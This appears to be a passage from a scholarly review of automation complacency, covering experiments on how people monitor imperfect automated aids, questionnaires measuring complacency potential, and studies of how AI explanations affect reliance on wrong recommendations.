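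It is also unclear what to count as reliability. Rein and colleagues asked whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show on controllers' main radar display. The program passed when they counted the many aircraft pairs for which it correctly gave no warning. When they left those pairs out, its score fell below even the lower end of the confidence interval.

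Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs of aircraft are going to conflict, and a program identifies 8 of them but also raises 12 false alarms. It is right about 986 pairs, or 98.6 per cent. Leaving out the 978 pairs it correctly didn't flag, it is right about 8 of the remaining 22, or 36 per cent. A controller who sees only the alerts would find that 8 of 20, or 40 per cent, are correct. Whether the program passes a 70 per cent threshold depends on which figure the employer uses.

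People seem to check alarms less often when a larger share of them are correct. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined data from 22 publications in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every rise of ten percentage points in the share of alarms that were correct, people accepted about seven points more of them without checking and checked about five points fewer. When the aid was silent, the corresponding changes were both about nine points.

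People switched from mostly checking to mostly accepting when about 70 per cent of alarms, or 60 per cent of silences, were correct. Schuler takes the closeness of these figures to Wickens and Dixon's threshold as a sign that people check appropriately. This reading is generous because the data on checking come from only three publications for alarms and two for silences. A 70 per cent threshold could also be much too low for a reactor and too high for a spam filter.

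*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit displays of nearby traffic, notes that people may continue to depend on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75 per cent, even when they would do better to ignore it. A busy person might do this to save effort for another task. The gain on that other task could outweigh the loss on the aided one, but a researcher who measured only the aided task would call the reliance a mistake.

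### Difficult decisions

Workload can come from the difficulty of a single task as well as from the number of tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, varied difficulty and reliability together. Thirty-six students classified shapes as circles or ellipses, some obvious and some close to the boundary between the two. Each student classified 400 shapes alone, another 400 with an aid that was right 82 per cent of the time, and another 400 with an aid that was right half the time.

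The researchers measured how efficiently people decided by comparing response times with and without an aid. If *F*(*t*) is the share of responses that people have made by time *t*, their measure is

*C*(*t*) = ln *F*_unaided(*t*) / ln *F*_aided(*t*).

A value of 1 means the aid made no difference to efficiency, and a higher value means it helped. For example, if people had responded to half the shapes within a second when working alone and to 70 per cent with an aid, *C* would be about 1.9.

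Even when the aid's advice was correct, *C* was generally about 1, so people gained no efficiency from it. They responded more slowly with the 50 per cent aid than with no aid, and more slowly when the advice was wrong than when it was right. The aids were more useful for difficult shapes. In a second experiment, the students used aids of different reliability in random order, and reliability influenced their behaviour less. This fits the earlier findings that people adjust poorly to reliability when they can't easily learn how much to trust each system.

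The experiment measured decisions made with advice, and the shape was always in plain view, so it provides little evidence about whether people stop looking. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students from the first experiment for being wrong more than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes. They took this as a sign that the students were not engaged. But students who followed the aid would have produced the same pattern, so the exclusion may have removed the people who relied on it most.

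### Where attention goes

If competing tasks draw attention away from the automation, people who miss a failure should have looked less at the information that would have revealed it. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested this in 2005 with air traffic controllers, who used an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. Fewer controllers detected a conflict when the aid failed to warn them than when they worked without it. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than they did when working without the aid.

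Moving the automated task to where people were already looking did not prevent poor monitoring in one experiment. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, put the gauges in the centre of the screen because earlier experiments had always shown them at the edge. Twelve people did the three flight tasks, half with automation that had a constant reliability of 87.5 per cent and half with automation whose reliability varied. Those with constant reliability still monitored poorly, and those with variable reliability still did well.

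In another 1997 study, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues went further and superimposed the gauges on the tracking task. Participants had to look at that part of the screen to keep the target centred, so the gauges stayed in central vision. They still missed failures, apparently because their attention was on the target.

The two display studies show that eye tracking is a limited measure of monitoring, as the Berlin experiments showed for click logs. A camera in a car or control room can record only where a person looks, so it would overestimate how well that person was monitoring.

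Attention can be at most part of the explanation, because something must direct it. The variable group in the 1993 experiment had the same three tasks and the same screen as the constant group, but kept catching failures. Variable reliability might have made people expect trouble, or the low-reliability blocks might have reminded them to look. Nobody recorded their eye movements or expectations, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

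### Expertise, practice and accountability

Most of these participants were not professional operators, but Metzger and Parasuraman's results with controllers suggest that expertise alone does not prevent poor monitoring. Scott Galster and Parasuraman found in 2001 that experienced general aviation pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automated engine-alerting system than without it.

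Experts also make commission errors. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, all the airline pilots who received a false message that an engine was on fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments were normal. About two thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Knowing what a real engine fire looks like may have helped them imagine the missing signs.

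Bailey and Scerbo found that practice with a system can make monitoring worse, but doing the task by hand may help if it comes at the right time. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy returned the gauges to manual control for ten minutes in the middle of a session. After the automation resumed, these participants caught more failures than people who had used it throughout. A short manual period might work because it makes people look at the gauges again, or because it breaks the monotony.

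Accountability reduces errors only under some conditions. Telling the airline pilots in the 1998 study that they would have to justify their performance did not reduce their errors, although pilots who felt more accountable made fewer. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for tracking or speed.

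The difference makes sense if attention is limited, since people who expect to be held accountable for their speed have a reason to check less. A hospital that rewards Ruth for finishing her round on time may therefore make her less careful with the dosing aid, even if it also tells her she is responsible for every dose.

### Tired operators who checked more

Checking takes effort, so fatigue could increase complacency, but the Berlin researchers expected that it could also reduce it. They had 32 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system once during the day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had an aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had one that also carried out repairs if the student agreed. As before, the researchers told everyone to check each diagnosis.

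| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Average sleepiness, from 1 (alert) to 7 (almost asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Half the students did the second session at night and the others did it during the day. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis at the end of that session, so no student had seen it fail before. The tired students checked more carefully and made fewer commission errors.

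The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and compensated by being careful, or that they kept busy to stay awake. With this extra care, the students found the work more effortful at night and responded more slowly to a secondary task. Those whose aid had been carrying out the repairs also had more trouble when they had to manage faults by hand again.

The result might not apply to a night nurse or a ship's officer. The students had a fairly light workload, had slept normally on other nights and knew that an experimenter was measuring them. Ruth and Ines, on an understaffed ward, may know they are tired but have no spare effort to compensate. Also, only 16 students encountered the wrong diagnosis in each condition, so the true difference in errors could be much smaller than seven to one. Still, the experiment shows that tired people don't always check less.

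Among the students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, those who followed it had checked less from the start. They opened an average of 76 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 95 per cent for those who rejected it. All of them worked under the same conditions, so the gap must be due to differences between the students or to chance.

### What the laboratory results allow

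Real systems fail far less often than most of the automation in these experiments. At 87.5 per cent reliability, the automation in the 1993 experiment failed 12 times an hour. If the loose cable caused the Royal Majesty's only serious GPS failure in three years, the laboratory failure rate was about 300,000 times the ship's. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could also impair performance with automation more than 99 per cent reliable, and the single-failure studies support this view. But even one failure in half an hour is frequent by the standards of a ship or a hospital, and laboratory sessions are too short to reproduce years without a failure.

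Real operators may catch more failures than participants do, because they have more training, more to lose and often colleagues who might notice an error. But they may also miss more, because they have had much longer to get used to a system that works and nobody has told them that the automation is about to fail. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of an effect than of how many failures a real crew would miss.

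We can infer something about disposition from the 1993 results. Suppose that half the people in each group were as trusting as Ruth and half were as wary as Ines. With constant reliability, people caught an average of 33 per cent of the failures, so the wary half could have caught at most 66 per cent, even if the trusting half caught none. With variable reliability, the average was 82 per cent, so the trusting half must have caught at least 64 per cent, even if the wary half caught them all.

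Even on the assumption that gives disposition the most influence, wary people in the worse situation did only about as well as trusting people in the better one, and on any milder assumption they did worse. The groups were small and could have differed by chance, but the 1997 experiment with central gauges found the same pattern in new participants. A situation can therefore produce complacent behaviour in people of very different dispositions. The averages do not show how much people differed within each group, and a group that caught 33 per cent of failures could have included some people who caught nearly all of them.

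## Measuring a person's tendency towards complacency

People in the same situation differ in how much they check a machine, and an airline or a hospital would like to know beforehand who will check too little. Psychologists have tried to predict this with questionnaires that measure complacency potential. They disagree about what complacency potential is, so their questions differ.

### A trait, an attitude or a tendency towards one system

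*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, by Stephanie Merritt and colleagues, treats complacency potential as a lasting trait, defined as a general tendency to be complacent in a wide variety of situations. On this view, a nurse who seldom checks her dosing aid probably seldom checks her satnav either. People's scores on the older of the two main questionnaires changed little relative to one another over three months, which gives this view some support.

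Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who designed that older questionnaire in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, instead regarded complacency potential as an attitude to automation that people acquire from experience. For example, a pilot might become complacent after skipping some items on the take-off checklist for years without consequence. The attitude would do harm only if an unchecked item failed when something else was wrong too, such as a heavy workload. Steady scores over three months fit both this view and the trait view, since an attitude may also last if nothing changes it.

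In Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, a person's complacency potential is specific to a system, because it depends partly on the system's reliability and the person's experience with it. The Berlin experiments suggest that it can even differ between two functions of one system. In *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, Radley similarly objects to questionnaires about automation in general, because a general score can hide differences between technologies, such as cars with different levels of automation.

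Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether the tendency carries over from one technology to another. They suggest asking people about several technologies and comparing how much scores vary between people (*σ*²_b) with how much each person's scores vary between technologies (*σ*²_w). The share of the variation that comes from general differences between people would be

*ρ* = *σ*²_b / (*σ*²_b + *σ*²_w).

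If the two variances were 3 and 1, this share would be 75 per cent, and Ruth's answers about her satnav would predict her answers about the dosing aid well. If the variances were 1 and 3, the share would be 25 per cent, and the hospital would do better to ask about the dosing aid itself.

### The 1993 rating scale

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman called their questionnaire the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. They began with 100 statements about automation, based on pilots' incident reports, earlier questionnaires about computers, and discussions with engineers and psychologists. Four readers who knew the subject chose 20 of the statements, four of which were fillers. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so totals for the 16 non-filler statements could range from 16 to 80. The 139 students who completed the final version averaged 58, and none scored below 40.

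Most of the statements concern machines people encountered in everyday life in the early 1990s. Respondents said whether they felt safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller, and whether they would rather have computer-aided laser surgery for a tumour than manual surgery. They also said whether searching a library's card catalogue by hand was more reliable than searching by computer.

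The researchers used factor analysis, which groups items by how closely people's answers to them correlate. It produced five groups, which they named general automation, confidence, reliance, trust and safety. They treated the last four as components of complacency. When 44 of the students completed the questionnaire again three months later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.87.

None of the 12 items in those four groups is about how often a person checks a machine. The closest is about worrying, when driving past a police speed trap, that the cruise control might not be working properly. A high total also doesn't necessarily mean that a person is overconfident. For example, computer searches probably were more reliable than leafing through cards, but a student who believed this would get a higher complacency score.

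Singh and colleagues expected the attitude to produce complacent behaviour only in combination with other conditions, such as inexperience with the equipment, high workload, fatigue or poor communication among the crew. The idea is plausible, but it makes the scale harder to test, because a researcher who finds no relation between scores and behaviour may have chosen the wrong conditions.

### Scores and missed failures

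*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) compared people's complacency-potential scores with how well they monitored automation. Twenty-four non-pilots did the usual three flight tasks while automation handled the gauges. Among those with high complacency potential, people with higher scores tended to detect a smaller share of the automation's failures (correlation −0.42). Extraversion was unrelated to monitoring. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who felt more energetic detected more failures at first.

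Singh described the relationship as modest, which may overstate its strength. If the high scorers were those above the median, the correlation came from only 12 people. With a sample that small, it would have to reach about −0.58 to be statistically significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.42 runs from −0.80 to 0.20. The data are therefore compatible with a strong relationship, none, or a weak one in the opposite direction.

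Splitting a sample at the median also means testing for a relationship twice, once in each half. If each test has a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one is almost 10 per cent. And it isn't clear why scores should predict monitoring only among high scorers. Perhaps the attitude has to reach a certain strength before it affects behaviour, but the median depends on who took part and need not match that threshold.

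### Boredom, absentmindedness and self-confidence

NASA researchers later tested the scale on 40 students, using the same kind of flight simulation. Prinzel (2002) reports in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* that people with high complacency potential monitored worse than everyone else, but only when the automation's reliability was constant. This fits the idea that the attitude and the situation have to combine to produce complacency.

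The researchers again divided people at the median, this time to compare the two halves. This ignores differences within each half but separates two people one point apart if the median falls between them. If scores are normally distributed, the split multiplies any correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80. The loss of precision is about the same as from discarding 36 per cent of the participants, so 40 people provide roughly as much information as 25 would without the split.

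The high scorers did worse at tracking too, with an average error of 30 compared with 16 for the low scorers. This counts against the view that complacent people shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, because then their tracking should have been at least as good as other people's. The high scorers also rated the work as more demanding, so perhaps they just found it harder to do three things at once.

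Their answers to two other questionnaires support that explanation. One measured boredom proneness, or how easily a person gets bored. The other measured "cognitive failure", meaning everyday absentmindedness such as failing to notice signposts on the road. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, gives the correlations:

| | Boredom proneness | Absentmindedness |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency potential | 0.60 | 0.71 |
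| Boredom proneness | | 0.72 |

Complacency potential therefore shared half its variance with absentmindedness, which is surprising because the questionnaire asks about things like cash machines and card catalogues. Absentmindedness may also explain most of the association between complacency potential and boredom proneness. These figures imply that the two would correlate at only about 0.18 among equally absentminded people, which is too small to distinguish from zero with a sample of 40.

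Prinzel nevertheless used the results to argue that boredom contributes to complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues had concluded in 1993 that boredom and complacency were distinct, because people whose only task was to watch the gauges should have been bored, yet caught nearly all the failures. Prinzel objected that Parasuraman's team had not measured boredom, and cited evidence that people find monitoring stressful and demanding. The objection is fair, but the NASA experiment doesn't show that boredom made anyone miss a failure, since it compared people who already differed in several ways.

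Another experiment was about self-efficacy, a person's confidence in being able to do a particular task. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, split 30 people, most of them trainee or qualified private pilots, into two groups at the median score on a self-efficacy questionnaire. The two groups had performed equally well on an earlier monitoring task. They then did the three flight tasks and could choose to hand the tracking over to the computer.

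Overall, the confident half monitored the gauges better, scoring 0.89 against the less confident half's 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The less confident people did especially badly when the automation's reliability was constant. But under high workload, 87 per cent of the less confident people and none of the confident people handed over the tracking, and the less confident then monitored the gauges better.

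People who handed one task to the computer probably had more attention left for checking another. A supervisor who judged complacency by how readily people delegate would have wrongly identified the half who delegated more as the poor monitors.

### The revised scale

Merritt and colleagues found the same distinction between delegating work and checking it when they wrote a new questionnaire. They thought the 1993 scale mainly measured trust, whereas researchers had since come to define complacency as failing to monitor automation, usually while busy with something else. They therefore wrote ten statements about using and monitoring automation, many of them about having a lot to do. They named no particular technology, so the questionnaire should date less quickly.

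The researchers recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and gave each one $0.50 for answering 60 questions. Removing careless and extreme responses left 475 people. They explored the pattern of answers in a random half of this sample and confirmed it in the other half.

The ten statements formed two groups of five. The "alleviating workload" group is about using automation to save effort, and includes a statement that it makes sense to delegate a task to automation when one is busy. The "monitoring" group is about whether checking is worthwhile, and includes the statement "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." The two groups correlated at only 0.14, so Merritt and colleagues recommend treating them as separate scales.

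Adding all ten ratings together would hide this difference. Suppose Ruth gives every workload item a 5 and every monitoring item a 1, because she is glad to have the dosing aid but thinks people should check it. Ines does the reverse. Both nurses would score 30, although only Ines thinks checking is a waste of time.

The respondents also completed the 12 items of the 1993 scale that its developers had published in full. Their answers didn't fit the original four groups or a single overall scale, although researchers often use the total as if the items formed one. Possible reasons include the four missing items and the outdated technology. The original sample may also have been too small, at about seven respondents per item. Research that Merritt and colleagues cite found that factor analysis identified the right groups 40 per cent of the time with five respondents per item, and 60 per cent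 with ten.

The safety group shows how much the results differed. It has only two items, one about cash machines and one about setting a video recorder to tape a programme automatically. For two items, the usual measure of internal consistency is

*α* = 2*r* / (1 + *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between them. Singh and colleagues reported an *α* of 0.95, which implies that the two answers correlated at about 0.90. The new sample had an *α* of 0.34, which implies a correlation of about 0.20. The lower figure seems more natural for two such different questions, and casts doubt on whether the 1993 groups were ever as coherent as they appeared.

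Radley tried to keep the older approach usable by replacing the obsolete technologies in its items with current ones, and gave the updated items to 99 psychology students. Radley predicted that people who used a technology more often would score higher. Only two of the 24 comparisons between frequent and infrequent users were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Radley also kept the original four groups of items without checking whether the new answers fitted them.

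### What the monitoring scale predicts

To see whether the new scales could predict behaviour, Merritt and colleagues asked people to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or flying a jet full of passengers on autopilot, and to say how often they would monitor the automation. Of the three complacency scales, only the monitoring scale correlated significantly with their answers (*r* = −0.38).

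High scores on the monitoring scale mean that a person is unwilling to monitor. The answers about imagined situations ran from 1 for never monitoring to 5 for monitoring constantly, so high scores there mean less complacency, although the paper calls this measure "hypothetical complacency". The negative correlation between the two therefore means that people who thought monitoring was a waste of time planned to do less of it, as one would expect. The paper's results section wrongly describes high scorers on the monitoring scale as less complacent, while its discussion correctly describes them as less inclined to monitor.

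The abstract also gives the correlation as −0.42, which is actually a regression coefficient from an analysis that controlled for the other complacency scales.

A correlation of −0.38 is much too weak to predict reliably how much an individual plans to check. If scores are roughly normally distributed and we pick two respondents at random, the one less willing to monitor will plan to check less about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

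Even this modest success may overstate how well the scale predicts. One of its items, about whether a busy person would watch automation carefully for errors, is nearly the same as the question it was supposed to predict. People also answered both in one sitting and may have wanted their answers to be consistent. Merritt and colleagues note that real behaviour can differ from what people imagine, and that professionals such as airline pilots might answer differently from an online sample used to satnavs.

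### Trusting machines and expecting perfection

The same survey measured two predispositions that are easily confused with complacency potential. One was propensity to trust machines, whose items included one about trusting them until there is a reason not to.

The other was the "perfect automation schema", a set of beliefs about how well automation performs. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues introduced the idea in 2002, after observing that people who viewed automation as nearly infallible lost more trust when it made errors. Merritt and other colleagues later divided it into two parts. The first, high expectations, is the belief that automated systems will reliably perform well. The second, all-or-none thinking, is the belief that a system either works perfectly or is broken.

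| Questionnaire | Correlation with the 1993 scale | Correlation with the monitoring scale | Correlation with intended monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 scale | – | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Alleviating workload | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Monitoring (unwillingness) | 0.05 | – | −0.38 |
| Propensity to trust machines | 0.54 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| High expectations | 0.38 | 0.26 | −0.25 |
| All-or-none beliefs | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

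The 1993 scale and the workload scale have much in common with propensity to trust, but the monitoring scale has little. If Ruth tends to trust machines, we can expect her to welcome the dosing aid, but we can infer very little about whether she thinks it needs checking.

High expectations had the second-strongest relationship with intended monitoring, which makes sense, because there is no point in checking a machine that never errs. All-or-none beliefs, such as the belief that one error means the system is broken, had almost no relationship with it. They may matter more after a failure, when they might lead to disuse, the opposite of complacency, in which a person stops using the system.

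According to Merritt and colleagues, all-or-none beliefs predicted a loss of trust after errors, but *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) summarises the same earlier research as linking these beliefs to higher trust. Both could be true of someone who trusts a machine completely until its first mistake. The two parts of the schema are also less distinct than they first seemed. Their underlying correlation was 0.05 and 0.38 in two earlier samples but 0.60 in the 2019 sample, and the questionnaire fitted the answers poorly.

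### Tests against observed behaviour

In 2019 Merritt and colleagues asked for studies comparing the monitoring scale with eye movements or with delays in noticing failures. Researchers have since used a German version of the scale in an experiment on AI advice, but the scale's reputation still rests largely on the online survey. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework for measuring human factors in cybersecurity, lists both questionnaires as measures of complacency without recommending one over the other, although they hardly overlap on monitoring.

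Yuan, Han and Sun (2025) looked at broader personality traits in *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems*. They collected complacency questionnaires, performance data and recordings of brain activity from 48 people doing several simulated tasks at once. People low in conscientiousness, low in agreeableness or high in openness were more likely to be complacent. Low neuroticism and extraversion made no significant difference, which agrees with Singh's finding on extraversion. Because the study tested several traits on only 48 people, some of these results could be due to chance, and they need repeating before anyone uses them to choose staff.

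*The effect of complacency potential on human operators' monitoring behavior in aviation* (2011) describes an eye-tracking study at the German Aerospace Centre, which selects pilots and air traffic controllers and wanted to identify people who would monitor well. In a simulation, participants either watched automated air traffic or controlled it by hand. Complacency potential had no effect on how they monitored or controlled the traffic. Tolerance of ambiguity did affect manual control, and conscientiousness changed the relationship between monitoring and manual control.

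This null result counts against selecting staff by their general attitude to technology, but not against the monitoring items, because it predates the revised scale. The simulation may be more useful for selecting staff, because it records how people monitor rather than how they say they do. A hospital could log how often Ruth and Ines check the dosing aid during a trial, as the Berlin researchers did with their students, but the trial would have to be as busy as the ward.

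## Explanations, expectations and reliance on AI advice

A logged trial of the dosing aid would show the hospital how Ruth and Ines check the aid as it is now. If its makers then added a one-sentence explanation under each recommendation, both nurses might start to check differently, and not necessarily in the same way. Designers have a reason to add such explanations, because the European Commission's 2019 guidelines list transparency among seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

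*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* describes an experiment that examined a system factor, transparency (in the form of explanations), together with a person factor, performance expectancy (how useful people thought the AI was).

### Expecting a system to be useful

Performance expectancy comes from research on why people adopt new technology. In the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, people intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues later built a larger model and renamed perceived usefulness "performance expectancy". These theories share Lee and See's sequence from attitude to intention to behaviour. Li and colleagues think this is probably why researchers call trust in automation an attitude but usually call trust between people a willingness.

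Acceptance researchers generally want expectancy to be high, because they study why people refuse technology that could help them. But high expectancy could be a risk when someone has to supervise the technology. If Ruth is convinced the dosing aid is useful, she may see less reason to check it. Her belief is partly about the aid, so expectancy is less purely a person factor than a general readiness to trust machines is.

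In 2022, Vorm and Combs reviewed the trust models of Mayer, of Lee and See, and of Hoff and Bashir, and proposed an acceptance model that includes both trust and transparency. Nobody had validated it by the time of the route-choice experiment. The model is a reason to study these factors together, but it doesn't show how they combine.

### Two predictions about explanations

An explanation might expose an error. Suppose the dosing aid recommends a low rate of heparin and adds that the patient's kidneys are weak. Ines can look at one line of the chart instead of spending four minutes on a calculation, and if the kidneys are fine, she knows something is wrong. Quicker checks are also worth making more often. By the square-root rule for the best rate of checking, she should check almost five times as often if a check takes ten seconds instead of four minutes.

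Some experiments support this prediction. Mercado and colleagues found in 2016 that people managing several unmanned vehicles were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when the system was more transparent. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose how much information to see was no better than a fixed setting.

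An explanation might make any advice seem sound. Eiband and colleagues gave people either real explanations or "placebic" ones, which told them nothing they couldn't already infer, and people trusted both. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) summarises similar results. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people agreed with recommendations more often when they received more information, even if it was fake. Genuine information can do harm too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were less able to correct a program's inaccurate prediction when they could see which variables it used and how it weighted them.

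The two predictions also differ on how explanations change the effect of expectancy. What people expected beforehand should matter less if explanations help them judge advice on its merits, but more if they read explanations as confirming what they already believe.

### Reasons for a detour

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, asked 60 people to guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city, a route-choice task adapted from an earlier military simulation. In each of three half-hour missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested six detours, two of which were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each suggestion while also watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commander. They could choose correctly without RoboLeader, because icons on a map marked possible hazards, and messages from the commander revealed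 whether a hazard was real or had cleared.

Some participants saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third group saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. In a second experiment with 60 new participants, the map also marked hazards on the proposed detour, and the reasons listed the hazards on both routes and how heavily RoboLeader had weighted them.

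| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 (first experiment) | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 1.50 |

In the first experiment, giving a reason reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted by about two thirds, and adding the age of the information raised the number again. Both changes were statistically significant. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* calls this a U-shaped relationship, which would mean that an intermediate amount of transparency is best. But Wright and colleagues had not told participants how to use the ages, so a four-hour-old report of a bomb might have seemed out of date to one person and still worrying to another. The result is therefore stronger evidence for harm from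 ambiguous information than for harm from too much information.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, used eye movements to look for the causes of the errors. They concluded that people who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while people who saw both the reasons and the ages were more likely to be overwhelmed. Counting accepted suggestions alone would not have revealed this difference.

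In the second experiment, the reasons made no significant difference. The largest change in the table is between the two experiments. People who saw no reasons accepted 3.25 wrong suggestions in the first experiment, where the map covered only their own route, and 1.00 in the second, where it also covered the detour. The instructions may partly explain this. In the first experiment, Wright and colleagues had told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so taking it unnecessarily did little harm. Once participants could see hazards on the detour, they had a reason to refuse it. Although this compares separate experiments, it suggests that showing people more of the situation can help more than showing them the agent's reasoning.

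In the first experiment, people who saw the reason alone gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trustworthiness and usability, and also accepted the fewest wrong suggestions. The ratings did not differ significantly in the second experiment.

Wright and colleagues also measured complacency potential beforehand, using an updated version of the 1993 scale. It made no significant difference in the first experiment. In the second, people with high scores rejected fewer wrong suggestions, but only among those who saw reasons. This is weak evidence that a predisposition affects behaviour only when a system explains itself, because the test for such an interaction was not significant and one of the groups contained only five people with low scores.

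The scores are also hard to interpret. People with high scores also rejected more of RoboLeader's correct suggestions and trusted it less, which is the opposite of what complacent people should do. One possible explanation is that the scale was reversed. Wright and colleagues report that 1 meant strong agreement and 5 strong disagreement, although most of the original statements favour automation. Their participants averaged 40 in the first experiment and 37 in the second, and nobody scored above 49, whereas the students who completed the 1993 scale averaged 58. Subtracting each score from 96, which reverses the scale, would change the averages to 56 and 59. If the scale was reversed, the people classed as prone to complacency were the least favourable to machines. This would explain their low trust, but not why they also accepted more wrong suggestions.

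*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* cites these experiments as a 2020 journal article, but gives the volume and pages of a different paper, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* by Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020). According to a US Army news release about that paper, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, people's confidence in a robot fell after it made a mistake, even when it showed its reasoning.

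### Nineteen route choices

The route-choice experiment used everyday conditions, with no danger, no second task and no need for training. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and mailing lists, and analysed the data from 90 of them. Each volunteer looked at 19 maps online and judged which of two routes was faster on each. A solid line showed the original route, and a dashed line showed an alternative that an AI supposedly recommended. The researchers simulated the AI by preparing every recommendation in advance.

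Labels on the map marked disruptions. In 15 cases, a disruption blocked or slowed the original route, so the AI was right to recommend the alternative. In the other four, the disruption was somewhere else, so the original route was faster and the AI was wrong. The researchers told participants that the AI was not perfect, asked them to decide as quickly as possible and gave them no feedback.

With each recommendation, a randomly chosen group also saw an explanation of the disruption, such as an accident or snowfall, and the purpose of the detour, such as avoiding a traffic jam. After the last map, everyone completed a German version of Merritt and colleagues' revised complacency scale, with "AI" in place of "automation", and answered four questions about how useful they found the AI.

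| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency potential, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | 3.17 |
| Willingness to hand over work, from 1 to 5 | 4.09 | 3.74 |
| Median share of wrong recommendations followed | 25% | 50% |

People who saw explanations reported less complacency potential, by 0.44 standard deviations, but followed more wrong recommendations, with the median rising from one in four to two in four. The difference in reported complacency potential was clear for handing over work to AI, but not for neglecting to monitor it.

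The explanations did not simply make people more willing to do what the AI recommended. On average, people who saw them followed about 25 percentage points more of the wrong recommendations but about 5 points fewer of the correct ones. Signal detection theory, which the researchers recommend for future studies, separates a general willingness to follow advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad. It measures this ability as

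*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of correct recommendations that people follow, *F* is the share of wrong ones, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means that people follow both equally often. If the two groups were about the same size, *H* was roughly 83 per cent and *F* 34 per cent without explanations, which gives a *d′* of about 1.4. With explanations, the figures were roughly 78 and 59 per cent, and *d′* was about 0.5. This is a rough estimate from group averages, but it shows a large loss of discrimination.

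The measure of complacency may be a poor guide to how well people did at the task, because it counts only wrong recommendations. By the same figures, someone who followed the AI every time, without looking at the map, would have chosen 15 of the 19 routes correctly. People without explanations also chose about 15 correctly, and people with explanations about 13. Someone who always followed the AI would have had the worst possible complacency score but done at least as well at the task as the average participant.

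Performance expectancy accounted for 17 per cent of the variance in self-reported complacency potential and 25 per cent in self-reported willingness to hand over work, but it did not significantly predict willingness to neglect monitoring. On its own, it also did not predict whether people followed wrong recommendations.

That changed when the researchers looked at the two groups separately. People with higher expectancy followed more wrong recommendations if they saw explanations, but expectancy made no difference among people who saw none. The researchers had expected explanations to weaken the influence of expectancy, but the interaction was statistically significant in the opposite direction (*p* = 0.003). They suggest that people without explanations had to study the map, whatever they thought of the AI, while explanations gave a false sense of security to people who already expected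 it to be useful.

Neither part of the revised scale correlated significantly with how many wrong recommendations people followed. The translation seems to have worked, though, because the answers fit the two separate scales that Merritt and colleagues had recommended. People's descriptions of their own behaviour were not a good guide to their reliance either. About 88 per cent said they had not trusted the AI blindly, but participants followed 46 per cent of the wrong recommendations on average.

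### What the route choices can establish

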